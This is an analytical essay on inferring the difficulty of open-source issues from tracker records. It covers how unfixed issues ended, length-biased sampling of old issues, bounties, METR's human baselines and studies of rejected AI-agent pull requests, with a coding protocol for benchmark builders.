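Flaky bugs made up 13% of the total but 52% of the unfixed bugs. A developer who can't trigger a failure has trouble finding its cause and can't easily check whether a change has removed it. An agent would have the same problem. However, Ding and Le Goues suspect that some flaky reports don't describe faults in the software. For example, a program might time out because a resource was briefly unavailable. The 86% may also be too high, because OSS-Fuzz can't easily verify a fix for a failure that comes and goes.

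The median time to a fix for data races in the Linux kernel is short, but it covers only fixed bugs, so it leaves out any races that nobody managed to explain.

Among the bugs that weren't flaky, timeouts and out-of-memory errors were unfixed more often than average, at 21% each. Ding and Le Goues suggest this is because these failures usually pose less of a security risk than other bugs, and because reproducing them takes a lot of time or hardware, which slows down every test of a possible fix. Low value and difficulty may therefore both contribute, but the data don't separate their effects.

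Closures by inactivity bots mostly reflect a lack of attention. In *Enabling a stale issue bot on my GitHub repositories*, Geerling explains that he had too little time to review his projects' issues regularly, and that many reporters never came back even after he spent half an hour on a reply. In SaltStack, a project in Wessel and colleagues' sample, maintainers changed the bot's settings 59 times in 2017. They gradually shortened the inactivity period that made an issue stale, which avoided flooding them with stale issues to check. The bot had closed more than 3,500 issues by December 2018, and the closing dates largely reflect these changes in settings.

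Some evidence suggests that bots close harder work more often, but it comes from pull requests rather than issues. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) found that in 20 large projects the bot intervened more often in complex pull requests. Apart from how long the pull requests had been open, though, the biggest differences concerned the people involved. Contributors had less experience in the project and a lower acceptance rate, and replies took longer. A complex change from a newcomer may go stale because it is hard to write, or because reviewing it is a lot of work and nobody volunteers.

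Many issues never get an answer. In the scientific workflow projects that *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* examined, 36% of the open issues were what the study calls ignored issues. Sometimes the whole project stops. Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues (2022), in *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects*, estimated that projects with at most 20 authors became inactive at 19 times the rate of larger ones. That figure is probably inflated, because a project that survives for ten years has more time to collect a twenty-first author. Still, a project with two volunteers can lose all its maintainers more easily than one with fifty, and its open issues then stay unfixed however easy they are.

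"Won't fix" usually means that fixing the issue had low value, while closure by a bot or an archived repository usually means that too few people were available to work on it. Only "cannot reproduce" is reasonable evidence of difficulty, though some of those bugs may not exist. Abandoned issues therefore shouldn't get a high difficulty label just because nobody fixed them.

### A coding rule for each ending

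| Ending | How to code it |
|---|---|
| Merged fix | Fixed on the date of the merge |
| Won't fix | Competing outcome on the closing date |
| Duplicate | Combine with the original and count from the earliest report |
| Cannot reproduce | Competing outcome, in a separate category |
| Inactivity bot | Competing outcome on the closing date |
| Archived repository | Competing outcome on the archiving date |
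| Reporter gone | Open until somebody closes it, then a competing outcome |
| "Completed", but with no fix on record | Uncertain, so analyse it both ways |

Measuring a bot-closed issue only up to its last human comment would leave out 67 days in which it was open and unfixed, making fixes look faster than they were.

If somebody reopens an issue, the tester should ignore the earlier closure and keep counting time. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) finds reopened issues from the history of status changes, ignoring any change made within five minutes of the previous one. This filter is useful because many such changes are presumably corrections of a wrong click.

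The difficulty label for a fixed issue can then come from a survival curve with the competing outcomes censored. Because this relies on a doubtful assumption, the tester should also calculate the label with every abandoned issue counted as unfixed until data collection ends. In the example with 100 issues, one that maintainers fixed at the end of the second year gets a label of 60% with the first method and 50% with the second, so it falls in the middle of three equal bands both times. Counting every closure as a fix would give it 90% and put it in the top band.

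These choices don't change the order of the fixed issues within one project, because each curve ranks them by how many days they took. The choices matter much more when comparing a project that uses an inactivity bot with one that doesn't. If an issue's band differs between the two calculations, the tester should leave it out of such comparisons.

A second check is to count the uncertain "completed" issues first as fixed and then as abandoned. If the results differ much, somebody needs to read a sample of those issues. Including some "won't fix" issues in the sample is also useful, because at least 3% of those that Panichella and colleagues read described problems that somebody had already solved.

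## Interpreting the age of an open issue

An issue that is still open has no ending to code, so its record gives only an age. That age sets a minimum for how many comparable issues it has outlasted, but an issue can outlast others without being harder. The chance that an issue open for five years is hard depends on which kinds of issue stay open that long.

### Three groups of issues

Suppose a project's new issues fall into three groups. Easy issues that get plenty of attention make up 40% and have a closing rate of 0.3 per month. Another 40% are easy but neglected, with a rate of 0.02. The remaining 20% are hard and get attention, with a rate of 0.05. As before, the closing rate is attention times the chance of success, and it stays constant as an issue ages.

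The share of a group still open after t months is e^(−rate × t). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an issue is hard, given that it is still open:

hard share = 0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.4e^(−0.3t) + 0.4e^(−0.02t) + 0.2e^(−0.05t))

For every 100 issues filed, these numbers are still open:

| Group | At filing | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, attended | 40 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
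| Easy, neglected | 40 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| Hard, attended | 20 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| **Hard share** | 20% | 25% | 8% |

In the first few months, age is evidence of difficulty because the easy, attended issues close quickly. The share of hard issues peaks at 26% between the seventh and eighth months. After that, nearly all the remaining easy issues are neglected ones, which close more slowly than the hard ones, so the share of hard issues falls and is back to 20% after two years. In this project, a two-year minimum age, like the one in the UQ benchmark of unsolved questions, would not raise the share of hard issues.

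If the 20 hard issues instead have a closing rate of 0.005, 18.8 of them are still open after one year and 14.8 after five. Their share of the open issues rises to 37% and then 55%.

The group with the lowest closing rate eventually makes up almost all of the old open issues. In the first version, that is the neglected group, and each year an issue stays open multiplies by 0.70 the odds that it is hard rather than neglected. In the second version, it is the hard group, and each year multiplies those odds by 1.20. So even when older issues are more likely to be hard, one more year is weak evidence of difficulty.

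The lower closing rate could mean that the issues are harder, or that people try the same hard issues a tenth as often, perhaps because the issues look unpleasant. In the second case, old issues would be a good place to look for hard problems, but age wouldn't measure how hard each one is.

### Finding out which pattern a project follows

The size of the backlog doesn't settle the question. *Wayback Machine* (2020), which reconstructs how bug trackers changed over a decade, found that the share of bug reports still open at the end was 15% for Mozilla, 20% for LibreOffice and 28% for Eclipse's Java tools. If users file issues at a steady rate for ten years, the first version of the example leaves 20% open and the second leaves 31%. Eclipse looks closer to the second, but lowering the closing rate of the neglected issues in the first version from 0.02 to 0.01 also gives 28%, without making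 any issue harder.

A better test is to give old issues the same amount of attention and count how many of them people can solve. A tester could draw 20 five-year-old issues at random and pay engineers to spend up to two days on each. About 2 of the 20 should be hard in the first version and 11 in the second, so even this small sample would usually distinguish the two versions. Using agents would be cheaper, but circular if the purpose is to check whether age predicts agents' results.

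Maintainers sometimes run a rough version of this test themselves. *Triaging open source with agents* (Déramond, 2026) describes how Bootstrap, a web design toolkit, used agents to examine its whole backlog. The project has two active core maintainers and 230 open issues and pull requests, a quarter of them more than three years old. One pull request corrected an image carousel that swiped the wrong way on old iPhones. It had gone unreviewed since July, and its automated tests had never run because a maintainer has to approve them for first-time contributors. An agent confirmed the bug and recommended merging the fix, which Déramond did on 4 October.

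Another Bootstrap issue, open since January 2023, is a request for page columns that adapt to the space around them. The agents prepared two working versions, and a maintainer had already drafted a broader one, but the maintainers still have to choose between them. The issue therefore fits neither the neglected group nor the hard one, and its age of nearly four years partly reflects an unmade design decision. Bootstrap's agents also give each item an "ease" score from 0 to 10, based on how much is left for a maintainer to do. An issue that needs a real design decision gets 0 to 2 even if an agent can write the code, so the score is not a ready-made label for coding difficulty.

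### Sampling the issues open on one day

Slow issues make up a much larger share of the issues open on a given day than of the issues users file, an effect statisticians call *length-biased sampling*. An issue that stays open for two years can appear in a sample taken on any of about 730 days, while an issue that closes within a day can appear on only one.

With steady filing, the number of open issues equals the number filed per month times the average number of months they stay open. If the project in the first version of the example receives 100 issues a month for many years, its tracker will look like this:

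| Group | Filed per month | Average months open | Open on any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, attended | 40 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Easy, neglected | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Hard, attended | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The easy issues that get attention are 40% of those filed but only 5% of those open, while neglected issues are 79% of those open. The average issue takes 25 months to close, but among issues open on a given day, the average time from filing to closing is 86 months.

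This bias also distorts a survival curve. Suppose a tester picks 100 open issues, 40 filed that day and 60 filed exactly a year earlier, and follows them for a year. People fix 20 of the new issues and 12 of the old ones. If the tester counts every issue from its filing date, all 100 go into the denominator for the first year of age. But none of the 60 old issues could have been fixed in their first year, because they had to be still open to be picked.

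The correction is *delayed entry*. Each issue joins the denominator only at the age it had when observation began.

| Year of age | Fixed | Denominator, uncorrected | Still open, uncorrected | Denominator, corrected | Still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 100 | 80% | 40 | 50% |
| Second | 12 | 60 | 64% | 60 | 40% |

Quanticate, a clinical-research company, describes the same correction for patients who enter a study some time after their diagnosis. Without the correction, patients appear to survive longer than they do.

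Correcting for delayed entry can't recover information about ages that nobody observed. If every issue in the sample is at least two years old, the tester can estimate how many two-year-old issues will still be open at three years, but not how many new issues will stay open for two years. The correction also doesn't change which issues are in the sample, so most of them may still be neglected ones.

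Length-biased methods use the ages at entry as extra information to get more precise estimates. *A Pairwise Likelihood Augmented Cox Estimator for Left-Truncated Data* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2018) says that they improve precision only if the entry times are uniformly distributed, and may otherwise give biased results. In an issue tracker, this roughly means that users must have filed issues at a constant rate. That is a bad assumption now that coding agents have made it easier to write detailed reports, so ordinary delayed entry is safer. Better still, a tester can usually avoid the problem by downloading the closed issues too and analysing every issue users filed in a chosen period.

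### What studies of long-lived bugs found

*An empirical study of long lived bugs* (Saha, Khurshid and Perry, 2014) examines why some bugs in four open-source projects took so long to fix. Over 90% of the bugs that survived for more than a year made the software worse for its users, so most were probably not trivial. Some waited a long time for somebody to take responsibility, and others weren't recognized as important at first. Many fixes were late for no specific reason. After examining the code changes, Saha and colleagues concluded that developers could have fixed many of these bugs quickly if they had set better priorities.

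This is good evidence that old bugs are often easy, but it probably overstates how often. A developer who searches for the cause for a day and gives up without commenting leaves the same record as one who never looked, so some of the delays "without specific reasons" may reflect difficulty. A small code change can also take a long time to find. Finally, an analysis of fixes excludes any bugs that nobody managed to fix.

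*Effective Bug Detection and Localization Using Information Retrieval* (Saha, 2016), a dissertation that includes the study of long-lived bugs, does include difficulty among the reasons, mentioning problems with detecting bugs, locating them in the code and fixing them. Long-lived bugs are therefore a mixture of hard and neglected ones, as in the three-group example, though these findings don't give the size of each group.

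In *BERT- and TF-IDF-based Feature Extraction*, Gomes, da Silva Torres and Côrtes later tried to predict from the text of a report whether a bug would be long-lived. Their data was about 50,000 bug reports from six projects, including Eclipse, Mozilla and the compiler collection GCC. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, to turn the start of each description into numbers, and trained five kinds of classifier on those numbers. They also trained several BERT variants to make the prediction directly.

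They measured success by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of long-lived bugs and the share of short-lived bugs that a classifier identifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The best result for each project was between 57% and 62%. No classifier did better than 56% with features based on word frequencies instead of BERT.

These figures should have been much higher if long-lived bugs were mostly hard and hard bugs usually looked hard in their reports. The second assumption is doubtful, because a report may describe only a symptom, and the classifiers that used BERT's features received at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. A current language model that could also read the code would surely detect more signs of difficulty.

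The definition of "long-lived" also weakens the evidence. Gomes and colleagues argue for a threshold of one year, but they labelled a bug as long-lived if its fix took longer than the project's median. Their results therefore concern the slower half of fixed bugs rather than the very old ones. They also excluded bugs that were still open, so their data couldn't have included their own example, a bug report from the Windows-compatibility project Wine that dates from December 2005 and was still open in January 2023.

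Gomes and colleagues cite earlier work by Giger and colleagues, who found that adding data from the first month after a bug is reported could improve predictions of how long it will take to fix. That would make sense if the wait depends heavily on how much attention the bug gets, because no one can tell from a new report who will respond to it.

### Old issues and old defects

In October 2026, security officials warned about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that the flaws had existed for decades and that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. These were *latent* defects, meaning faults in the code that nobody had reported. They had no open issues, so their age as issues was zero when the researchers found them. The decades they spent in the code therefore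 don't show that people had tried and failed to fix them.

News about AI finding very old bugs usually concerns latent defects like these. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem, according to the announcement. This is evidence that the flaw was hard to *detect*, at least for those tests, but very little evidence of how hard it was to fix once somebody knew where it was.

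Latent age and time to resolution can even be inversely related. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) compared dormant bugs, which users reported only after the project had released the next version, with other bugs in 20 Apache projects.

| | Dormant | Not dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from report to fix | 5 days | 8 days |
| Median size of fix | 19 lines | 10 lines |
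| Median earlier commits by the developer who fixed it | 748 | 278 |

The dormant bugs had larger fixes and more often involved unusual cases or errors in the order of operations, which Chen and colleagues consider harder to debug. Yet developers fixed them sooner, probably because more experienced people worked on them. A label based on time to resolution would wrongly rank the dormant bugs as easier. These comparisons depend on reporters correctly listing the earliest affected version, and about a quarter of the fixed bugs listed no version.

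In the Linux kernel, the contrast is clearest for BPF, which runs user-supplied programs. Its bugs seem to be found quickly but take a long time to fix. Jenny Guanni Qu analysed 125,183 kernel bugs using a tag that links each fix to the change that introduced the fault. According to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, the median bug stayed hidden for 0.7 years and the longest-lived for 20.7. It's FOSS reports that BPF bugs stayed hidden for 1.1 years on average, compared with 4.2 years for drivers of the CAN bus, a network used in vehicles. But BPF had the longest median time to resolution of the fifteen parts of the kernel that Bai and colleagues compared.

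Researchers often use "lifetime" both for the time since a fault was introduced and for the time since it was reported, so testers should check which starting point a dataset uses. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) covers Defects4J and BugsInPy, two collections of real bugs used to test debugging tools. It defines a fault's lifetime as the time from its introduction to its fix, and estimates the introduction from the oldest version in which the fault can be reproduced. Many of the faults lasted for months or years, but these lifetimes don't show how long anyone knew about them.

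### Issues that no longer apply

The code around an open issue keeps changing. Somebody may rewrite the faulty component for another reason and remove the bug without knowing about the issue. A project may also drop the feature or stop supporting the affected version. The issue then keeps getting older although there is nothing left to solve.

The best figures on this come from Next.js, a framework for building websites. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes how the Next.js maintainers used an agent to review 2,244 open issues. For each issue, the agent read the discussion, searched for related code changes and, if necessary, tried to reproduce the bug on the reported version and current ones. It then looked for evidence against its own conclusion. Maintainers checked the results before closing any issues.

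By 4 September 2026, they had closed 1,462 issues, including some outside the review:

| Main reason | Issues | Share of closures |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

The percentages are shares of the closed issues, not of the backlog. Users filed 218 new issues during the review, so about 2,460 were open at some point. The first five reasons cover 1,213 of these, so roughly half of the issues that looked unsolved needed no fix of their own.

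Some of these closures may be wrong. Users asked for only three issues to be reopened, but Hernanz published that figure while many of the issues were still within the 14-day period for objections. People who reported a bug years ago may also have stopped using the software. Even so, age alone would be a poor guide unless a very large number of the closures were wrong. The project had earlier tried closing issues after 18 months or two years of inactivity, which Hernanz says removed some reports it should have kept.

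Obsolete issues can weaken the evidence from age even in a project where hard issues close slowest. In the second version of the three-group example, 27 of every 100 issues are still open after five years, and 55% of those are hard. If the tracker also contained 15 issues of the same age that had been fixed but never closed, the hard share of open issues would drop to 35%.

Testers should therefore remove obsolete issues before using age as a label. This used to take a lot of skilled work, but the Next.js agent needed an average of 30 minutes per issue, or roughly 1,100 hours of computing for the whole backlog. Some real bugs appear only occasionally, so one failed attempt to reproduce a bug isn't enough to discard an issue. The Next.js agent recommends closing an issue only if it has other evidence.

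If an open issue has already been fixed, a tester can still measure its time to resolution by using the date of the fix. In June 2020, a Bootstrap user asked for pop-up boxes to stay open when someone clicks inside them. A later pull request made the change, but GitHub didn't close the issue because the pull request targeted version 6 before that became the project's default branch. Déramond's agents found nine open items that somebody had already fixed, including this one. Its time to resolution should end when the maintainers merged the pull request, not when they noticed that the issue was still open.

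Drift can also change how hard a live issue is. A rewrite may put the faulty code in one place and make an old bug easy to fix, or the bug may become harder to fix because the only person who understood the component leaves. An agent given today's code then faces a different problem from the one people faced when the issue was new. Before using a long wait as evidence of difficulty, a tester should check how much of it came after the last major change to the relevant code.

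## Counting failed human attempts

A count of failed attempts should be a better difficulty label than an issue's age, which doesn't show whether anybody worked on the issue. The count helps separate how often people try to fix an issue from how likely each try is to succeed, but the attempts are hard to find.

### What leaves a trace

Issue trackers have no entry for a serious attempt that didn't produce an accepted fix, so a tester has to infer failed attempts from other events.

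| Trace | How good is it as evidence of a failed attempt? |
|---|---|
| Linked pull request closed without merging | Good if the change didn't work, poor if nobody reviewed it or wanted it |
| Merged fix that maintainers later reverted | Good, unless they removed a working change for another reason, such as a release deadline |
| Issue reopened after a fix | Good, unless somebody had closed it by mistake |
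| Issue reassigned to another person | Weak, because the first person may never have started |
| Unclaimed bounty | Very weak, because an offer of money isn't an attempt |

One bad fix can lead to both a reversal and a reopened issue, so a script that adds up events would count it twice. Counting code changes can also overstate the number of failures. In *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes*, Yue, Meng and Wang matched 2,455 bugs in the office software LibreOffice to 7,846 patches that mentioned them, or about three per bug. The extra patches aren't necessarily failed attempts, because programmers often make nearly the same edit in several places, and only 36% of these repeated edits in LibreOffice arrived in a single patch. Several patches can therefore be parts of one solution, as can the successive revisions that reviewers ask for in the Linux kernel.

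Successful attempts nearly always leave a public record, but people who look at an issue for an hour and give up usually don't, so the visible record overstates the success rate. Suppose each attempt at an issue has a 10% chance of success. On average, nine people fail before one succeeds. If only one failure in five becomes public, the tracker shows an average of 1.8 failures and one success, which looks like a success rate of about 36%.

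The attempts that go unrecorded probably aren't a random sample. A programmer needs a candidate fix to open a pull request. If ten people give up on a hard-to-trace crash before changing any code, the tracker shows no attempts, while an issue with an obvious but wrong solution may have several. The lack of recorded attempts is therefore poor evidence that an issue is easy.

### From a count to a chance of success

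A tester can turn the count into an estimate of the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. The usual starting point is a *uniform prior*, which treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before anyone has tried. After s successes and f failures, the average of the plausible values is:

estimated chance of success = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

For an issue that nobody has solved, s is zero and the estimate is 1 ÷ (f + 2).

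| Failed attempts | Estimated chance of success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.002 to 0.28 |

The ranges are wide. Even after three failures, it is plausible that the next person has a better than even chance.

The estimate also depends on why each attempt ended. Suppose an issue has three unmerged pull requests. The first corrupted data, the author of the second started a new job and stopped replying, and no maintainer looked at the third. Only the first should count as a failure. Because the counts are so small, excluding the other two raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.33.

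The uniform prior assumes that half of all serious attempts succeed on average, which may be wrong for a particular project. If 80% succeed, and the tester gives that average the weight of five attempts, the formula for an unsolved issue becomes 4 ÷ (f + 5). Three failures then give 0.50 and ten give 0.27. Within one project, the choice of prior doesn't change the order of the unsolved issues, since more failures always mean a lower estimate. The choice does matter if the tester reads the estimates as probabilities or compares them across projects.

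The formula also treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but a second contributor may learn from the first one's mistakes or copy them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists correlated runs and selection on the number of runs among the possible sources of bias in estimates from repeated agent attempts. Both problems occur in issue trackers, where people usually stop once somebody succeeds and keep working only on issues they care about.

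### Why pull requests fail

Two large studies of stalled pull requests give very different impressions of how often the code was the problem.

Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *On Wasted Contributions*, looked for pull requests that outside contributors had abandoned in ten large projects, including Kubernetes and Rust. GitHub doesn't mark pull requests as abandoned, so the researchers excluded those that had been merged or recently updated and searched the discussions of the rest for terms such as "stale" and "no response". They identified 4,450 of 265,325 pull requests as abandoned. In a check of 100, seven had been rejected rather than abandoned.

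They then read 354 of the abandoned pull requests and recorded the probable reasons, sometimes more than one for each:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty addressing the maintainers' comments | 45.8% |
| No timely review | 22.6% |
| Difficulty fixing failures in automated checks | 20.9% |
| Difficulty merging with newer code | 14.1% |
| No answer to a question | 9.3% |
| Approved but never merged | 6.5% |

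Maintainers who couldn't agree, duplicated work and a few rarer reasons account for the rest.

The largest category includes contributors who had no time as well as those who lacked the knowledge, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone. Most left without giving a reason, and the annotators had to guess it from the discussion. Merge problems can also result from slow review, because the code keeps changing while a contribution waits for months.

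Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, found much less evidence of technical trouble. They collected 14,234 pull requests that an inactivity bot had marked as stale in 19 projects, and coded a sample of 1,500 general discussions. Of these, 76.6% stalled because somebody was unavailable or had stopped responding. Authors and reviewers were about equally likely to go silent. Only 7.3% stalled over technical problems or failing tests.

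Part of the gap comes from the samples. Khatoonabadi and colleagues looked for cases in which the contributor had left, while Rahman and colleagues included any pull request that the bot had marked, some of which may have been merged later.

The reasons also varied with the kind of comment the coders read. Rahman and colleagues separately coded 1,452 sets of comments attached to particular lines of code. Technical and dependency problems made up 22.5% of the reasons in these line comments, three times their share in the general discussions, and code quality made up 17.5%. Fewer than half of the stalled pull requests had any line comments, and those are the ones that somebody had reviewed. A tester who reads only the general discussion will therefore miss many technical objections, though relying on line comments alone would leave out most of the pull requests that nobody reviewed.

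One pull request to gRPC, a system for communication between programs, was clearly a failed attempt. The reviewer explained that the author had changed the wrong build system, so the change couldn't fix the reported problem. In the mapping program QGIS, a reviewer wanted to know the benefit of a change before approving it. If the author never replies, a script can't distinguish the QGIS pull request from the gRPC one, but the QGIS one provides no evidence that the problem was hard.

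### Bounties

A bounty is a payment offered for solving an issue. If a bounty stays open for years, that doesn't necessarily mean people tried to earn it and failed.

In *Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 3,509 issues with bounties posted on Bountysource, worth $406,425 in total. About 2,000 of these bounties had gone unclaimed. The researchers read the closed issues among them and found that developers had solved 479, about a quarter of all the issues with unclaimed bounties.

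Only 19 of those 479 discussions gave a reason for leaving the money uncollected. In nine, several developers had solved the issue together and the platform couldn't split the payment. In seven, a developer didn't want to work for money. According to *Product Team*, a forum page of the marketing-software project Mautic, the platform, Bountysource, had reportedly become insolvent and stopped paying developers in early 2023, so one developer who fixed a Mautic issue couldn't collect the bounty.

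Old issues may be harder to solve even when money is available. The share of issues with a paid bounty fell from 53% to 30% when the first offer came more than 180 days after the report. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these issues may be harder, but that more of them may also be obsolete. In one case, somebody offered $5 for a feature in an Ubuntu Phone application nearly a year after the request, and the project closed the issue because nobody used Ubuntu Phone any more.

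Bounty size correlated only weakly with success (0.14), so a typical offer probably did not attract many serious attempts. The bounty itself mainly shows that somebody wanted the issue solved. Bountysource also let developers announce that they had started work, and an announcement with no later solution is usable evidence of an attempt.

### A setting where every attempt is recorded

For its human baselines, the timed runs behind its time horizons, METR paid professionals and recorded their screens. It therefore knows who tried, for how long and with what result, which is information that issue trackers lack.

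Human attempts often failed. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 558 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench, the two sets of longer tasks. Their appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same number of successes, so the failure rate was 49% or 38%, depending on which runs are counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a failure rate of 39% for the full HCAST set, with no successful baseline for 79 of the 189 tasks.

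A few failed attempts may not mean that an issue in a tracker is unusually hard. Skilled professionals failed around four in ten attempts at the tasks in METR's original study, even though METR had checked that people could complete them. If every attempt at an ordinary task has a 60% chance of success, three people in a row will fail about 6% of the time. In a tracker with thousands of issues, many ordinary ones could have three failures by chance.

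METR used only the successful runs to calculate how long each task takes, because estimating how the chance of success grows with time would have required many more runs, and because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as getting bored, being interrupted or lacking expertise in the field. Baseliners also earned bonuses for success and speed, so it could make sense for them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more profitable task.

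Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that averaging only successful attempts makes the task times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If people who would have needed 12 hours gave up after six, only the faster workers remain in the average.

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) distrusts METR's human baselines because people could drop tasks that weren't going well and mostly had to stop after eight hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that weaker engineers would have taken longer if they had been able to continue, so the times describe only the people who did best on each task. Longer task times would mean longer time horizons for the models.

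That post proposes comparing models with the baseliners' success rates instead. By its calculation, GPT-5 was at least as reliable as the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% time horizon was only 2.3 hours. This comparison includes the failed runs, but it counts quitting for better pay as a lack of ability. METR estimated the baseliners' 50% time horizon at about 1.5 hours, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. It considers this figure artificially low because baseliners quit for better pay.

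The failed runs can also improve the time estimates. A person who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes that person more than three hours, so the run is right-censored in the same way as an open issue. Suppose four people attempt a task:

| Person | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Solved |
| B | 2 | Gave up |
| C | 4 | Solved |
| D | 8 | Gave up |

The geometric mean of the two successful times is two hours. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates that 75% of people have not solved the task after the first hour. B then leaves the sample, so only C and D remain when C solves the task at four hours, and the estimate halves to 37.5%. This is the first time it falls below 50%, so the median is four hours, twice the geometric mean.

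Censoring failed runs works well if people quit for reasons unrelated to their progress, such as boredom or interruptions. It is better than discarding those runs, which makes the times too short even when quitting is random. Lack of expertise is harder to handle. Someone who quit because they had no idea how to begin might never have solved the task, and the estimated time would then be too low even with censoring.

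In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) agrees that treating failures as censored times would increase the measured task lengths. But other errors have the opposite effect, so the published horizons aren't necessarily too short overall. METR says the human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in a normal job, because the baseliners have much less context. It also expects random errors in the human times to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

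Failed attempts can also leave a task without a measured time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks because it had no valid measurement, for example when too few people succeeded. The tasks that people find hardest are therefore among the most likely to have an estimated time.

The same analysis would require records of hours, which issue trackers almost never contain and which are expensive to collect. In a reply to abstractapplic, Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining tasks.

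### Attempts by AI agents

Since 2025, many of the failed attempts in trackers have come from coding agents. Three studies used the same collection, released in November 2025, of 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Current agents are far more capable than those from 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the reasons for failure are still useful for deciding what to count.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined the 8,106 pull requests that tried to fix something. Maintainers merged 65% and closed 26% without merging, and the other 9% were still open. In a sample of 326 closed ones, the most common reasons were:

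| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Another pull request solved the issue | 22.1% |
| Failing tests | 18.1% |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 15.3% |
| Inactivity | 9.2% |
| Low priority or obsolete issue | 8.0% |

With build and deployment failures included, about 39% of the unmerged pull requests failed for technical reasons. A script that counted every unmerged pull request as a failure would therefore be wrong about most of them.

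The reasons also differed greatly between agents. Failing tests were the reason for 50 of the 91 rejected fixes by OpenAI's Codex, while inactivity was the reason for 27 of the 50 by Cognition's Devin. Fixes by GitHub's Copilot were most often rejected because another pull request had solved the issue. The same number of closed pull requests can therefore mean different things depending on which agent a project uses.

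*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests of all kinds, including new features and documentation. In 38% of them, no person meaningfully engaged with the work before it was closed. Another 23% duplicated other pull requests, and 22% had faults in the code.

Some apparent attempts contain no work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that 26 of 306 rejected fixes failed because the agent broke down or hit a usage limit. In some of these, the agent had changed no lines.

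Agents change what a failed attempt indicates. Before 2025, a pull request usually meant that somebody had cared enough to spend an evening on the problem, but now it may be agent output posted ten minutes after somebody pasted in the issue. Failing privately also takes less effort. A maintainer can run an agent on 50 issues, publish the 30 fixes that work and leave the other 20 unreported, so the public record understates failures even more.

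Ten attempts by the same agent also provide much less evidence than ten attempts by different people. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most of METR's two-hour tasks, so a second run often just repeats the first. Nguyen and Fithian include this correlation in their model. A standard approximation for the number of independent attempts that n correlated ones are worth is:

effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

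Here ρ is the correlation between runs. If ρ is 0.5, ten failures count as about 1.8 independent ones, and the estimated chance of success is roughly 0.26 instead of 0.083.

Counting agents' failures would also make it circular to test the label against agents' results. The label should therefore count only human attempts, with agent attempts in a separate column. For recent issues this is only partly possible, because a person can submit an agent's code without saying so. Abujadallah and colleagues had to exclude Codex because the Codex label didn't show how much of a fix the agent had contributed. Attempts from before 2025 are more likely to be purely human, although people were already using AI assistants by then.

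### A coding protocol

Reading every attempt takes time, but a benchmark with a few hundred issues may have few enough candidates to make it practical. The tester should fix the rules in advance:

1. Choose a cutoff date, normally the date of the code snapshot that the agent will receive, and ignore everything after it.
2. Search for pull requests and commits that mention the issue, as well as formally linked ones. Add reversals, reopenings and comments in which somebody describes a try that didn't work.
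3. Combine all traces of one person's work on one approach into a single attempt. A new approach by the same person counts separately.
4. Keep an attempt only if it includes a relevant code change or a real diagnosis. "I'll take this one" isn't enough.
5. Record whether a person, an agent or both did the work, or that this is unknown.
6. Read the general discussion, the line comments and the test results, and code the outcome as a technical failure, another ending or unclear.

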